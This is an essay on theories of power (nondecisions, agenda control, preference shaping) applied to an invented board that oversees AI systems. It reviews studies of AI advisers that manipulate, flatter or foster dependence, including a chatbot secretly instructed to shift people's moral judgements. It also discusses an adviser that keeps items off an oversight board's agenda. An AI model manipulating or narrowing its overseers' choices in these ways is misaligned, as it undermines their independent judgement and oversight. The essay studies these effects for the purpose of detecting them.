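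For Lukes, a firm can exercise power without knowing that anyone is afraid of it, provided it could have known. A drug company that sells a dangerous drug exercises power over the public even if its scientists are unaware of the danger, because they could have tested for it. Cigarette companies did not exercise that kind of power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. On this view, the firm in case 3 exercises power over the silent members if it could have discovered their fears, perhaps by talking to people who had left the board. This rule is sensible for assigning blame but less useful for protecting the board, which loses the same proposals whether or not the firm could have known.

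People who seem powerful can also be anticipating the reactions of those they seem to control. An adviser whose recommendations the board always accepts may be adapting to the board, like the president who sends Congress only bills it will like. *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* (Wolfinger, 1971) mentions a study of Seattle in which a researcher identified a "power structure" of big businessmen. Most of them favoured a proposed right-to-work law, which would have restricted compulsory union membership, but they were afraid to support it publicly, and it failed. In Springdale, too, the village board gave way when residents organised behind a measure, because it feared that they would otherwise run candidates against board members.

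Records of proposals and votes will not show who was adapting to whom, but direct observation might. Wolfinger, who had observed Mayor Lee of New Haven and his closest aides, reports that Lee worried constantly about the next election. He also reports that by the early 1960s people in the city had come to see the Citizens Action Commission, the advisory committee that never opposed Lee's plans, as under the mayor's control. This supports Dahl's view that the commission had little power. It does not quite rule out the opposite view, since a mayor can worry about both voters and businessmen.

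### Clean air in Gary and East Chicago

The most ambitious early attempt to study a nondecision was Matthew Crenson's 1971 book *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution*, in which he asked why many American cities had failed to make an issue of their dirty air. According to Lukes, Crenson showed that neither the amount of pollution nor the social make-up of the population could fully explain the differences between cities. He then compared Gary and East Chicago, two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana that were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago acted to control its air pollution in 1949, but Gary did not do so until 1962.

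Crenson attributed the delay to Gary's single dominant company, US Steel, and its strong party organization. East Chicago had several steel companies, and it lacked a strong party organization when it passed its ordinance. For a long time, US Steel's reputation for power was enough to keep anyone in Gary from raising the issue. Then, for some years, attempts to raise it failed. When Gary finally passed an ordinance, largely because the state or federal government might otherwise have stepped in, officials wrote it with the company in mind. US Steel seldom intervened directly at any stage.

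In the middle period, campaigners faced another obstacle besides fear. One recalled that company executives would agree that air pollution was terrible and then do nothing either way, and thought a fight might have achieved something. Open opposition would have given the campaigners an opponent to organise against and the newspapers something to report. This differs from anticipated reactions, because the campaigners had already spoken up. A powerful firm's silence can therefore hold back an issue in two ways, by leaving people to imagine the worst and by denying them a public quarrel.

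Two cities are a small sample, so Crenson went on to analyse interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. The main results, as Lukes reports them, were these:

- Air pollution tended not to become a prominent issue where industry had a reputation for power.
- It also did worse where industry kept silent about it.
- Strong party organizations generally held it back. Parties of that kind traded in specific favours, and clean air goes to everyone.
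- Where industry had a great reputation for power, however, a strong party improved the issue's chances, because it wanted to gain industry's influence for itself.
- Where business and industrial development was a local concern, people tended to ignore dirty air.

The fourth result fits poorly with the account of Gary, which had both a strong party and a powerful company. If the pattern held there, the party should have helped bring the issue up, and US Steel's reputation would have to explain more of the delay than the comparison with East Chicago suggests.

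The last result contradicted the pluralists' belief that issues rise and fall independently. Crenson argued that collective issues, such as clean air, encourage other collective issues, and that issues of other kinds tend to displace collective ones. A board that spent every meeting on speeding up releases might likewise never consider withdrawals, even if its members disagreed about every vote. Greer's account of water pollution is a partial exception, because campaigners in Gary put their energy into air pollution, which was more urgent, and had little left for the water.

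### Other explanations for the silence

The most serious rival explanation is concern about jobs. Lukes thinks it safe to assume that Gary's residents would rather not be poisoned, as long as cleaner air need not mean unemployment. Greer suggests that many people in Gary doubted they could have cleaner air without losing jobs, and had some reason to. Officials worried that pressure over water pollution would drive US Steel out of the city, and the cost of pollution controls often contributed to decisions to close older mills. Workers also had good reason to suspect that they would pay for environmental reforms.

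Perhaps, then, the residents weighed clean air against their wages and chose the wages. In the calculation, the net benefit of an ordinance would have been small, and they might have kept quiet even if they had been sure of getting one. US Steel would still be part of the explanation, since the residents faced that choice because one company employed so many of them. But its power would have come from their fear that an expensive mill would close, rather than from their fear of retaliation. A credible promise not to punish anyone would remove only the fear of retaliation.

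East Chicago was also a steel city, and its people presumably also cared about their jobs, yet it acted thirteen years earlier. It had several employers, though, so losing one would have done less damage. The comparison therefore supports the claim that dependence on a single company delayed the ordinance, but it doesn't show how much of the delay came from US Steel's reputation and how much from a reasonable fear of ruin.

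Later research suggests other possible causes. According to Hunnicutt and Henderson (2023), in *Air Pollution's Impact on Political Participation in the U.S.*, air pollution itself reduces political participation because it threatens people's health and makes collective action harder. This could help explain silence in dirty cities generally, but not why Gary and East Chicago, which were equally dirty, acted at different times. Szymanski (2025), in *Air Pollution Control in New Jersey and Ohio*, looks to the institutions each state had inherited to explain why New Jersey built much stronger controls than Ohio after the Second World War, although both states were heavily industrialised and worried about staying competitive. Differences between states cannot explain the gap between Gary and East Chicago, which were in the same state, but differences between their city governments might.

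Another problem is that industry's reputation for power could be a result of an issue's absence as well as a cause of it. Local leaders who have seen an issue make no progress may conclude that industry must be powerful. Interviews would show the same correlation in both cases. The history of Gary is better evidence on this point because it follows the order of events in one place.

Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, found Crenson's 51-city study ingenious but objected that it reduced the cities to "statistical artifacts". This is true of the interviews, which cannot show how power worked in any one city, but Crenson combined them with two detailed case studies, and each method makes up for some of the other's weakness.

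### Can anyone study what did not happen?

Nelson Polsby, a political scientist who defended Dahl's methods, thought that studying non-events faced an insurmountable obstacle. For every event that happens, he wrote in 1963, an infinite number of alternatives do not, and a researcher has to decide which of them matter. Polsby was willing to count outcomes that a significant number of people in the community wanted and did not get. If those people pursued their goals openly, Dahl's method had a reasonable chance of finding them. He would not accept a list of important non-events drawn up by outsiders.

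Bachrach and Baratz's first answer, in 1963, was that even if a nondecision is invisible, a researcher can discover people's grievances and observe the values and rules that keep those grievances from becoming issues. This meets much of Polsby's objection because it limits the search to things that somebody wanted. The remaining disagreement is about people who want something but do not openly pursue it. Polsby's method would miss the Springdale administrators, although Vidich and Bensman discovered their grievances.

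Another way to choose non-events is to compare similar cases. A similar city next door to Gary already had an ordinance, so people could see that Gary might have passed one in the 1950s without consulting an outsider's values. Wolfinger notes that another political scientist, Andrew McFarland, had suggested this method. For the invented board, the list might include any power that several similar boards have debated and this one has not.

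Wolfinger raised a harder problem, which Lukes sets out. If people don't do what a researcher's theory predicts they would do if left to themselves, either someone exercised power over them or the theory was wrong, and Wolfinger saw no way to tell which. The board member's calculation shows how easily the two can be confused. A researcher who assumes that longer testing is worth 10 to the member will expect a proposal and suspect the firm when none comes. But if longer testing is worth only 3, even a chance of 0.5 gives an expected benefit of 1.5, and the member would keep quiet anyway.

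Lukes replies that the difficulty of showing that someone exercised power does not prove that nobody did. This is correct but does not support any particular accusation. His better reply is that a researcher can look for separate evidence of what people would have done otherwise and of how the powerful party stopped them. Private interviews might show how much the members value longer testing and what they expect the firm to do. If members start proposing longer testing when the firm's reputation declines, while their opinion of testing stays the same, the firm was probably part of the reason for their earlier silence. If they still propose nothing, the accusation looks much weaker. Such evidence can help distinguish the two explanations, though it may be hard to get.

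Finding out why people stayed silent may be harder than Bachrach and Baratz's theory implies. Wolfinger points out that in *Power and Poverty* they expected direct questioning to achieve little, because the people concerned might be unaware of what had happened, want to conceal it or be preoccupied with their defeat. He complains that they surveyed Baltimore residents for the same book but hardly used the answers. He also mentions a reason for silence other than fear. The economist Mancur Olson had argued that an individual can rationally abstain from collective action because one person's contribution makes so little difference. This explanation fits a resident of Gary better than a member of a seven-person board, where one person's contribution matters more.

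His most damaging criticism is that the definition in *Power and Poverty* is too broad. Read literally, it implies that a decision-maker makes a nondecision "every time he wins". The Baltimore examples support this criticism, because they include opposite actions, which makes it hard to say what the definition would exclude. Bachrach and Baratz counted both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on city task forces as nondecisions. They even included the main business association's warm support for racial integration, arguing that it deepened the split between middle-class and militant black residents.

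A narrower definition avoids most of this. It counts something as a nondecision only if it suppresses or thwarts a challenge before or outside an open decision on that challenge. A proposal that the board debates and rejects is therefore an ordinary defeat. An appointment or a task force counts only if there is evidence that it stopped a particular demand. The theory then covers less, but evidence can show that an investigator's claim is wrong.

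The two sides were closer on the general point than their language suggests. In *Rejoinder to Frey's “Comment”* (1971), a reply to the political scientist Frederick Frey, Wolfinger agrees that researchers who look only at open conflict miss many exercises of power. He says that he knows of no one who disputes this, and recalls that Dahl had counted proposals that passed without opposition. But Dahl's measure still missed proposals that their supporters never made.

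### Covert control and general bias

Debnam's main objection was that Bachrach and Baratz had conflated covert control with the mobilization of bias. In covert control, someone stops a challenge to their own interests, whereas a mobilization of bias may operate without anyone directing it and may even frustrate the people in charge. For instance, a custom of unanimity would obstruct a powerful chair along with everyone else. Debnam also thought that the ordinary study of decisions could provide everything the concept of a nondecision required.

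Bachrach and Baratz replied to Debnam the same year in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975). They argued that, in a reasonably stable political system, the people who mainly exercise power are those who shape or reinforce the norms, precedents, institutions and procedures behind the political process, rather than those who make decisions or set agendas. Researchers who study decisions take this background as given and examine power only within it. In a note, Bachrach and Baratz added that Debnam had contradicted himself by holding that decision analysis could observe such acts while also describing them as non-events that nobody could observe.

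They were right that a study of decisions can take too much for granted. New Haven's Board of Finance is a good example, because the rules on school spending had settled a great deal before any of the votes Dahl counted. But they acknowledge that their claim about who mainly holds power is an assumption. The claim also doesn't answer Debnam's point that an account of power should distinguish a person who works to shape a rule from a rule with a bias nobody intended.

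This is probably the most useful distinction in the dispute for an overseer, because the remedies differ. If the adviser in case 2 removed the question about withdrawing systems to protect the firm, the board could discipline or replace the adviser. If the question is missing because every agenda follows a form designed for release applications, a new adviser using the same form would leave it out too. The board would have to change the form, or let any two members add an item without the adviser's consent.

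An investigator could often find out which it was. Old drafts of the agenda might include the item, and the adviser's correspondence might contain requests for it. If there are no such requests, the investigator could ask former members, who have less to lose, whether they ever thought of making one. For the silent members in case 3, the investigator could compare how often the board proposes longer tests for the powerful firm's systems and for similar systems from small companies. A large gap would need explaining, though the reason might be that the powerful firm submits better evidence.

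All of these methods work only if someone wanted the issue raised, or at least if people raised it in a comparable place. They are of little use if every board overlooks the same issue and no member feels that anything is missing. In 1970 Bachrach and Baratz would have presumed that such members agreed. By 1975 they suspected that their idea of interests was too narrow for cases without dissent, and that Crenson and Lukes might be right to look beyond what people say they want.

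## How influence changes what people want

Lukes looked beyond stated wants because he found Bachrach and Baratz's view of power too narrow in three ways.

One is that it still focuses on decisions, meaning conscious choices between alternatives. An agenda form designed for release applications can keep withdrawals off the agenda without anyone choosing to exclude them, and a company or party may follow a policy that no single member chose.

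Lukes also objects to the requirement of observable conflict. It fits badly with Bachrach and Baratz's own list of ways to secure compliance, since authority and manipulation can both work on people who feel no conflict. It also leaves out what he calls the supreme exercise of power, getting others to have the desires one wants them to have. Dahl himself had described something like this in early nineteenth-century New Haven, where a patrician elite governed and the general population seems to have shared its belief that it was entitled to govern. A researcher who studied who won contested decisions there would have found few such decisions.

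The remaining objection concerns grievances. It is unclear whether a grievance must be an explicit demand or can also be an undirected complaint about daily life or a vague feeling of unease. A board member who leaves every meeting slightly uncomfortable, and cannot say why, might tell an interviewer that nothing was wrong. More seriously, if power can shape what people notice and want, it can stop a grievance from forming. Treating the absence of grievances as proof of real agreement rules out that possibility by definition.

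The argument establishes that power might lie behind a board's contentment, but people who are genuinely content also raise no objections. The sociologist Charles Tilly, whom Lukes cites, listed other reasons why people comply with arrangements that hurt them. They may be resisting in secret, or getting enough in return. They may value the esteem or identity that the arrangement gives them. They may not see their true interests, or they may lack the means to rebel. They may also comply because of force and inertia. Several of these reasons can apply to someone whose wants have not changed.

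### Four ways to change a want

Controlling which facts and options people see changes what they want by changing their beliefs, including their beliefs about what is worth wanting. Suppose a board member favours short tests because every summary from the adviser describes long tests that found nothing. The member still wants to keep dangerous systems off the market. If someone shows the member the long tests that did find something, the preference for short ones should disappear. If it does, the influence changed the member's opinion about how to achieve that goal. If the preference survives, the influence may have changed something deeper, or the member may have had other reasons all along.

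Socialization gives people standards. A newcomer spends time among people whose approval matters, sees what they praise and laugh at, and picks up a sense of what is normal and which reasons are good. Correcting a fact has less effect on these standards, because they determine which facts seem important. Lukes takes his main example from John Stuart Mill's *The Subjection of Women* (1869). Mill wrote that men wanted women's sentiments as well as their obedience, and that education taught girls to see submission and living for others as their duty and their nature. In his account, a wife also had a practical reason to learn to please her husband, because she depended on him for every privilege and could achieve most of her ambitions only through him. The board members who go on secondment to the firm are in a far milder version of this position. They pick up the firm's standards from colleagues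 they like, and some may hope for a job there.

People can adapt their desires to what seems possible without being taught to. The social theorist Jon Elster explains this with the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. When an option moves out of reach, or seems to, a person comes to think less of it, which removes the discomfort of wanting something unobtainable. Elster regards this as a causal process that happens without the person's awareness. The fox therefore differs from a Stoic, who trains desires deliberately, and from someone who has tasted the grapes and knows that they are sour.

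Lukes reports an example from the economist Amartya Sen. In 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine, a survey asked widows and widowers about their health. Women were considerably worse off in health and nutrition, yet only 2.5% of the widows described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 48.5% of the widowers. No widows chose "indifferent", the more subjective description, while 45.6% of the widowers did. Sen attributes the difference to quiet acceptance of deprivation. The figures show that people's reports can differ greatly from their condition, but they can't show whether the widows no longer wanted better health, no longer noticed that theirs was bad, or thought it improper to complain to an interviewer.

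The missing question in case 2 can also change what board members want, through adaptation. Members who can never vote on withdrawing a released system may come to think the board doesn't need that power. Agenda exclusion, the second face of power, would then have produced preference shaping, the third. An investigator who asked members in the first year what they would like to discuss would have heard several complaints about withdrawals, but one who asked some years later might hear nothing about them.

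Resignation after repeated defeat can look much the same from outside, but it starts from a history of trying and losing. People first stop expecting to succeed, then stop trying, though they may go on wanting the same thing for much longer. A member who has proposed longer tests five times and lost each time may still think them a good idea, but feel tired at the thought of a sixth attempt. Unlike the silent members in case 3, who have estimated their chances and would speak if the odds improved, a resigned member has stopped estimating and might not notice that the odds had changed. Even a small unexpected victory might encourage such a person more than any amount of new information would.

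### Whether anyone has to intend it

All four mechanisms can be used deliberately. An adviser can hide test results, a firm can design its secondments to win members over, and a chair can keep a power out of reach or repeatedly defeat a proposal to discourage its proposer. But each mechanism can also work without anyone intending it. A summary template can leave out the same kind of fact every time, colleagues can pass on their standards by working alongside someone, and something can be out of reach by circumstance, as grapes are when the vine grows too high. Repeated defeat may discourage people even if their opponents simply disagreed with them.

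The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu went further and denied that people accept the social order because of deliberate propaganda. In one of his examples, professors judge students by categories they learned as students, then choose as colleagues the people who do well by those categories, so they reproduce the faculty without planning to. Lukes finds Bourdieu's observations rich but doubts that they explain much. Bourdieu writes of unconscious strategies and of social structure being "inscribed" in people's bodies, and it is unclear whether this is more than a suggestive metaphor.

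Elster doubts that the powerful can produce willing compliance on purpose. He argues that some mental states are essentially by-products, meaning that trying to bring them about prevents them. Trying hard to fall asleep, for example, keeps people awake. Elster thinks that resignation and similar states belong in this class, so he finds it implausible that rulers deliberately induce them. The alternative is to say that subjects are resigned because their resignation benefits the rulers. In his view, that explains nothing unless someone can identify a feedback mechanism by which the benefit keeps the resignation going.

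Lukes replies that it is far from obvious that these states are by-products. He sees no reason why manipulation could not produce them, though anyone who alleges manipulation needs evidence. He adds that power can shape desires without anyone intending it, and that feedback mechanisms may well exist.

Lukes seems to be right about by-products. The examples that make Elster's idea attractive are mostly states that people try to produce in themselves. Trying to make somebody else resigned is not self-defeating in the same way, and an office could probably do it by repeatedly losing a complainant's file. Elster's demand for a mechanism is harder to meet, because it requires describing the mechanism, not just saying that one may exist. A mechanism is fairly easy to describe for an AI adviser. If a developer trains the adviser on users' approval, and users approve of answers that make them more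 dependent, then training will favour those answers even though nobody asked for dependence. Researchers can measure whether users do approve of such answers.

### Gaventa's Appalachian valley

The best-known attempt to find all three faces of power in one place is John Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness* (1980). Gaventa had studied with Lukes at Oxford and planned his research around the three views, so he was applying a theory he already favoured. He chose the Clear Fork Valley, a coal-mining area on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee, where a British company called the American Association had owned most of the land since the late nineteenth century. Gaventa wanted to know why the people there, who were poor even though the land was rich in coal, so rarely rebelled.

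People who stay quiet give little direct evidence of what they would otherwise want, so Gaventa relied on comparisons. He compared the valley at different times, from the company's arrival through the union battles of the 1930s to the community politics of the 1970s. If the residents had been content, changes in the balance of power should have made little difference to their demands. He also compared local miners with miners elsewhere. In 1969, reformers in the United Mine Workers tried to remove the union's autocratic president, Tony Boyle. Miners around the valley stayed overwhelmingly loyal to him, although they had much the same grievances as the miners who revolted.

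In Gaventa's account, each face of power strengthened the others. The company arrived with far more money than the mountain farmers and won the early contests over land. Owning the land gave it control of jobs and houses, so residents who complained risked losing both, and questions such as how little tax the company paid stayed out of local politics. Long exclusion also affected how residents thought, because people who never took part in decisions had little chance to work out what they wanted from them, and each defeat made the next attempt look more foolish. Their silence in turn meant the company seldom had to defend its position. A challenge therefore has to undo these obstacles in roughly the reverse order. People have to see that their situation could be different, then organize and get their complaint onto an agenda, before they can fight over it openly.

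People did protest when control loosened. During the Depression the coal companies could no longer offer steady work, and miners in the area briefly turned to a radical union, which employers and local authorities crushed. From the late 1960s, outside organizers and money gave residents a little independence. Residents first set up their own services, such as a health clinic, then challenged the company over land, taxes and strip mining.

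The slowness of this second revival is some evidence that more than fear had kept people quiet. If the residents had always known what they wanted and had only been afraid to say it, we would expect them to make demands as soon as it was safe. But organizing also takes time, and a family that depends on one owner for both house and job has good reason to keep quiet even if its wants haven't changed. Gaventa's evidence for the first two faces of power is strong, but his evidence for the third is harder to separate from it, partly because he thinks all three worked together.

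### Compliance as a mask

In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), the political scientist James Scott argues that outsiders regularly mistake prudence for consent. The book opens with an Ethiopian proverb: "When the great lord passes, the wise peasant bows deeply and silently farts." Scott drew mainly on studies of slavery, serfdom, untouchability and prisons. People in these conditions flatter their masters and defer to them in public, but among themselves, in slave quarters, taverns and secret religious meetings, they mock the masters and imagine the social order reversed. Historians see mostly the public performance, because that is what the records contain.

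Scott distinguishes two theories of false consciousness. The thick theory holds that subordinate people believe in the values that justify their position, and the thin theory holds only that they think their position is inevitable. He rejects both for the societies he studied. He argues against the thin theory that slaves and peasants rose up fairly often and almost always lost, so if they misjudged their situation, they were too hopeful.

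Lukes accepts much of the evidence but denies that it refutes the third face. Scott's examples come from places where coercion was open and severe, and he himself holds that coercion makes willing compliance less likely. Quieter forms of power might therefore produce willing compliance where open coercion failed to. Lukes also objects that when no evidence from behind the scenes exists, Scott presumes that compliance is tactical, which is the point in dispute. The same person may also be partly pretending and partly convinced. Scott concedes something similar when he says that the case of Gaventa's valley supports both the thick and the thin theory.

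Scott also allows that people may come to accept their subordination if they have a prospect of rising out of it. Members of a regulatory board fit this exception better than they fit his account of peasants, because few of them are as subordinated as serfs and some can expect good jobs in the industry they oversee. His method of comparing what people say in public and in private is still useful, because a board's minutes also record a public performance. If members praise the firm in meetings but make fun of its safety claims over lunch, the firm has probably not changed what they want, and the board's problem is closer to the fear in case 3 than to the changed outlook in case 4.

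The political scientist Adam Przeworski has a less dramatic explanation of compliance, which is that wage-earners consent to capitalism when they act as if they could improve their material conditions within it. He argues that this consent has limits, and he thinks delusion can't last on a mass scale. A board might likewise go along with the firm because its members get something they want in return, perhaps early access to technical information. What they want would not have changed, and the arrangement should end if the information stopped coming. However, Przeworski's claim about delusion applies to whole populations, so it is less reassuring about a group of seven.

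### What conversations with AI systems change

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and two other institutions, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. *Who's in Charge?* counts a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it led someone to hold inaccurate beliefs, make value judgements that were not authentically their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. One Claude model screened the conversations, and another rated the relevant ones for each kind of distortion on a four-level scale from none to severe. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a scale this short.

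Values rarely appear in a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Severe potential for distorted value judgements, such as a user trusting only the AI's ethical guidance, was rarer but still appeared in more than one in 10,000. The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had happened, and found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%, including messages that users sent at the AI's suggestion and then regretted. They found no distorted value judgements.

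That zero is weak evidence that values stayed the same. The method could detect a distorted value judgement only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation, and a person who has fully adopted someone else's values has nothing to regret. Sharma and colleagues make this point too. Lukes's third complaint applies here as well, because the measure depends on people feeling aggrieved. The study also analyses each conversation separately, so it could not follow anyone from week to week.

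Another of its results is relevant to Elster's demand for a mechanism. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of approving ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues also found that a preference model, which scores answers during training, sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher, even though its makers had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. Most of the feedback loop that could make Claude more disempowering is therefore present, but these results don't show that training has had that effect.

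Several experiments that followed people for longer report lasting changes of opinion. In Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 53 young adults in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who had performed poorly. They then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four others with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. The first chatbot argued for leniency if the original rating was above five and for strictness if it was below. Among the 47 people who returned after two weeks, ratings that the chatbot had tried to lower fell from an average of 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation and 6.81 at the follow-up. In a smaller group with low ratings to raise, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44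 and then 4.67. Ratings of the scenarios discussed with the second chatbot hardly changed.

The paper's title is broader than what the experiment measured. Participants judged the same scenarios again, so the result covers only their verdicts on those cases, and how severely they wanted to punish the wrongdoers changed only slightly and inconsistently. The shift might also be a statistical artefact, because extreme answers tend to be less extreme the second time someone asks, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle. Stable averages in the control scenarios don't rule this out, because those averages started near the middle, where movements up and down could cancel out. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that excluded this explanation, but a design that pushed some people away from the middle would be more convincing.

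People's opinion of an adviser does not always affect what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a real donation decision after talking to a chatbot, after talking to another person, or with no advice. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the groups.

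*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) comes closest to measuring values directly. The researchers gave 200 American adults three dilemmas, each of which set personal ambition or freedom against duties to others. Participants wrote advice on each dilemma and then filled in a standard questionnaire about their own values. For the second dilemma only, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed not to recommend anything or argue for any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about the same considerations. Compared with the readers, those who talked to an AI shifted towards personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the difference had almost vanished.

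Nobody in this experiment was trying to change anyone's values, so it illustrates influence without intent. Conversations took a few minutes longer than reading, so extra time to think may account for part of the effect. The shift was short-lived, so it may not change people's character, but it could still affect their decisions. A board that votes right after discussing a question with an AI adviser might vote before its members' priorities have shifted back, and this could happen at every meeting.

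### Wanting the adviser and deferring to it

The clearest changes in what people want concern the AI itself. Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it, and one can change without the other, as happens in addiction. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether this happens with AI companions. They altered a language model's internal activity to vary its friendliness by degrees, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

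At first people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same month, sadness at the end of conversations grew, and grew faster with the warmer versions. By the end of the month, people who had used a relationship-seeking version scored 5.83 points higher on intending to seek AI companionship, after adjusting for their initial answers. Using the AI for a month had no measurable benefit for their emotional or social health. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that a relationship-seeking version added one such person for every 23 who used it.

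A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation. A month later, the version they had used made no detectable difference to how much AI companionship they wanted. Repetition therefore seems to matter, though the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies. They also measured the new wants while the daily conversations were ending, so the result doesn't show how long those wants last afterward. Both studies concern the desire for company, which a board's adviser may never encourage. The nearest equivalent would be board members who feel uneasy about deciding without the adviser, even when its advice has been getting worse.

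Influence can also change whom people want to ask for advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to an AI that affirmed their views, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People in the neutral group were more inclined to seek advice from friends and family than from their AI. The affirming AI narrowed that gap by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, a small effect. People who used it were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 against 5.70 out of seven, but they spent no less time with others. Feeling understood, rather than greater certainty, accounted for much of the shift towards the AI. In another experiment, 500 people tried all three styles, and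 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming one.

An oversight body has some protection against a biased adviser as long as its members also want to hear from other people. But outside scientists and dissatisfied colleagues are harder to talk to than an adviser who agrees with the members. If the members gradually come to prefer the easier conversations, they may stop wanting a second opinion even though no one has argued against getting one.

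Repeated use may produce some of these changes even when the system isn't specially designed to please. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask an AI for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Some used an AI that knew personal details about them, and others used one that didn't. Perceptions of the AI's competence and usefulness, and feelings of closeness to it, changed mainly with repeated use, and personalisation mattered less. But everyone in the trial talked to an AI, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of using one from the effect of answering the same questions for five days.

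There is less evidence on how deference changes over time. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that most research on AI-assisted decisions covers a single session. One exception, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), followed people for four weeks as they discussed news with an AI that helped them recognise false stories. Agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5% by the fourth week, while signs of independent thinking stayed at around 7%. The paper describes this as a slide into uncritical acceptance, but some of the extra agreement may have been sensible, because the AI's help made people's beliefs more accurate. Their failure to learn to spot false stories without the AI is more worrying.

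*Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that people's goals shift over months whether or not they use the AI, so longer studies will need comparison groups that do not use it. It criticises most ways of measuring and modelling language models' behaviour for treating the user's preferences as fixed.

People can come to defer more without any change in their values if checking becomes harder for them. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people on mathematics and reading comprehension. After only 10 to 15 minutes with an AI assistant, participants did worse and persisted less once it was taken away. The effect of years of such help on experienced professionals could be smaller or larger. Still, the result suggests that the members in case 5 might want to examine each recommendation as properly as before but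 give up sooner when they try, and no survey of their values would detect this.

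## Measuring power over a decision-maker

Growing deference that a survey of values would miss should still show up in what the board decides. Dahl's 1957 article includes a formula for this. The amount of A's power over B, which he called M after the German word *Macht*, is the probability that B does something if A intervenes, minus the probability that B does it if A does not:

M = p₁ − p₂

In Dahl's example, a student has about one chance in a hundred of reading a book over the holidays. If Dahl asks him politely to read it and the chance stays the same, M is zero and Dahl has no power over the student. If Dahl threatens to fail him and the chance rises to 99 in 100, M is 0.98. M can also be negative. If a son would always have stayed home to mow the lawn, but always goes swimming when his father asks him to stay, the father's M is −1.

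Suppose the invented board blocks a release with probability 0.6 when the adviser recommends blocking it, and with probability 0.2 when the adviser makes no recommendation. M is then 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. This figure describes only one adviser, one means of influence and one kind of decision. Dahl saw no satisfying way to combine different kinds of power on a single scale. He could get ten students to an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could keep about half the students who parked near his office from staying past the time limit. He thought it meaningless to ask whether he or the police had more power.

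An investigator might estimate the two probabilities by counting. If the board blocked 30 of the 50 systems that the adviser warned about, and 10 of the 50 on which the adviser was silent, the estimates are 0.6 and 0.2. But the adviser probably warns about the more dangerous systems, which the board would have blocked more often anyway. Dahl deliberately avoided saying whether power is a kind of causation, and his formula, read literally, measures only an association. Withholding the adviser's recommendation in randomly chosen cases would solve this problem, though few boards would risk it with dangerous systems.

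Dahl met a related difficulty when he and two colleagues ranked 34 American senators by their influence over foreign policy and taxes between 1946 and 1954. They had records of how each senator voted but not of what the senator did beforehand, so they used the vote as evidence of the earlier activity too. A senator who guessed what the majority would do and voted with it would then rank at the top. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. An adviser who guesses what the board will decide and recommends it could likewise have an M of 1. The board could detect this by having its members write down a provisional view before they read the recommendation.

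### Where the formula registers nothing

In case 2, the question about withdrawing released systems never reaches a vote. The board orders a withdrawal with probability zero whatever the adviser says about the items on the agenda, so M is 0 − 0 = 0.

The arithmetic could cover this if an investigator treated leaving the item off as A's action and holding no vote as B's response. Suppose the board votes on withdrawals in 30% of years when a neutral clerk writes the agenda, and never when the adviser writes it. The probability of no vote is then 1 with the adviser and 0.7 without, so M is 0.3. This supports Baldwin's view that Dahl's concept was broad enough to include the second face of power. But to measure the omission, the investigator has to suspect it first and then find years or boards in which somebody else wrote the agenda.

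In case 4, the second probability is the problem. Suppose the board used to approve 60% of the firm's riskier systems. After ten years of courses and postings, it approves 90%, whether or not the firm lobbies for a particular one. Comparing releases with and without lobbying gives 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, because the courses have raised both figures. Comparing the board before and after the courses gives 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, but the firm's systems may also have become safer in that time.

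*Power and Luck* (2012) sets out the political philosopher Brian Barry's distinction between power and luck. Barry took power to be the ability to change outcomes, in the direction one wants, from what they would otherwise have been. What they would have been without one's intervention is a matter of luck. In a single vote, the firm in case 4 is lucky to have a friendly board, but it may have done much to make the board friendly over ten years.

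### The relevant counterfactual

The relevant counterfactual, as Lukes calls it, is what B would have done, thought or wanted without the influence. Open conflict makes it easy to identify. If a member argues for a release until the adviser persuades the chair to stop it, we can assume that the member would otherwise have voted for it. Without open conflict, an investigator needs indirect evidence.

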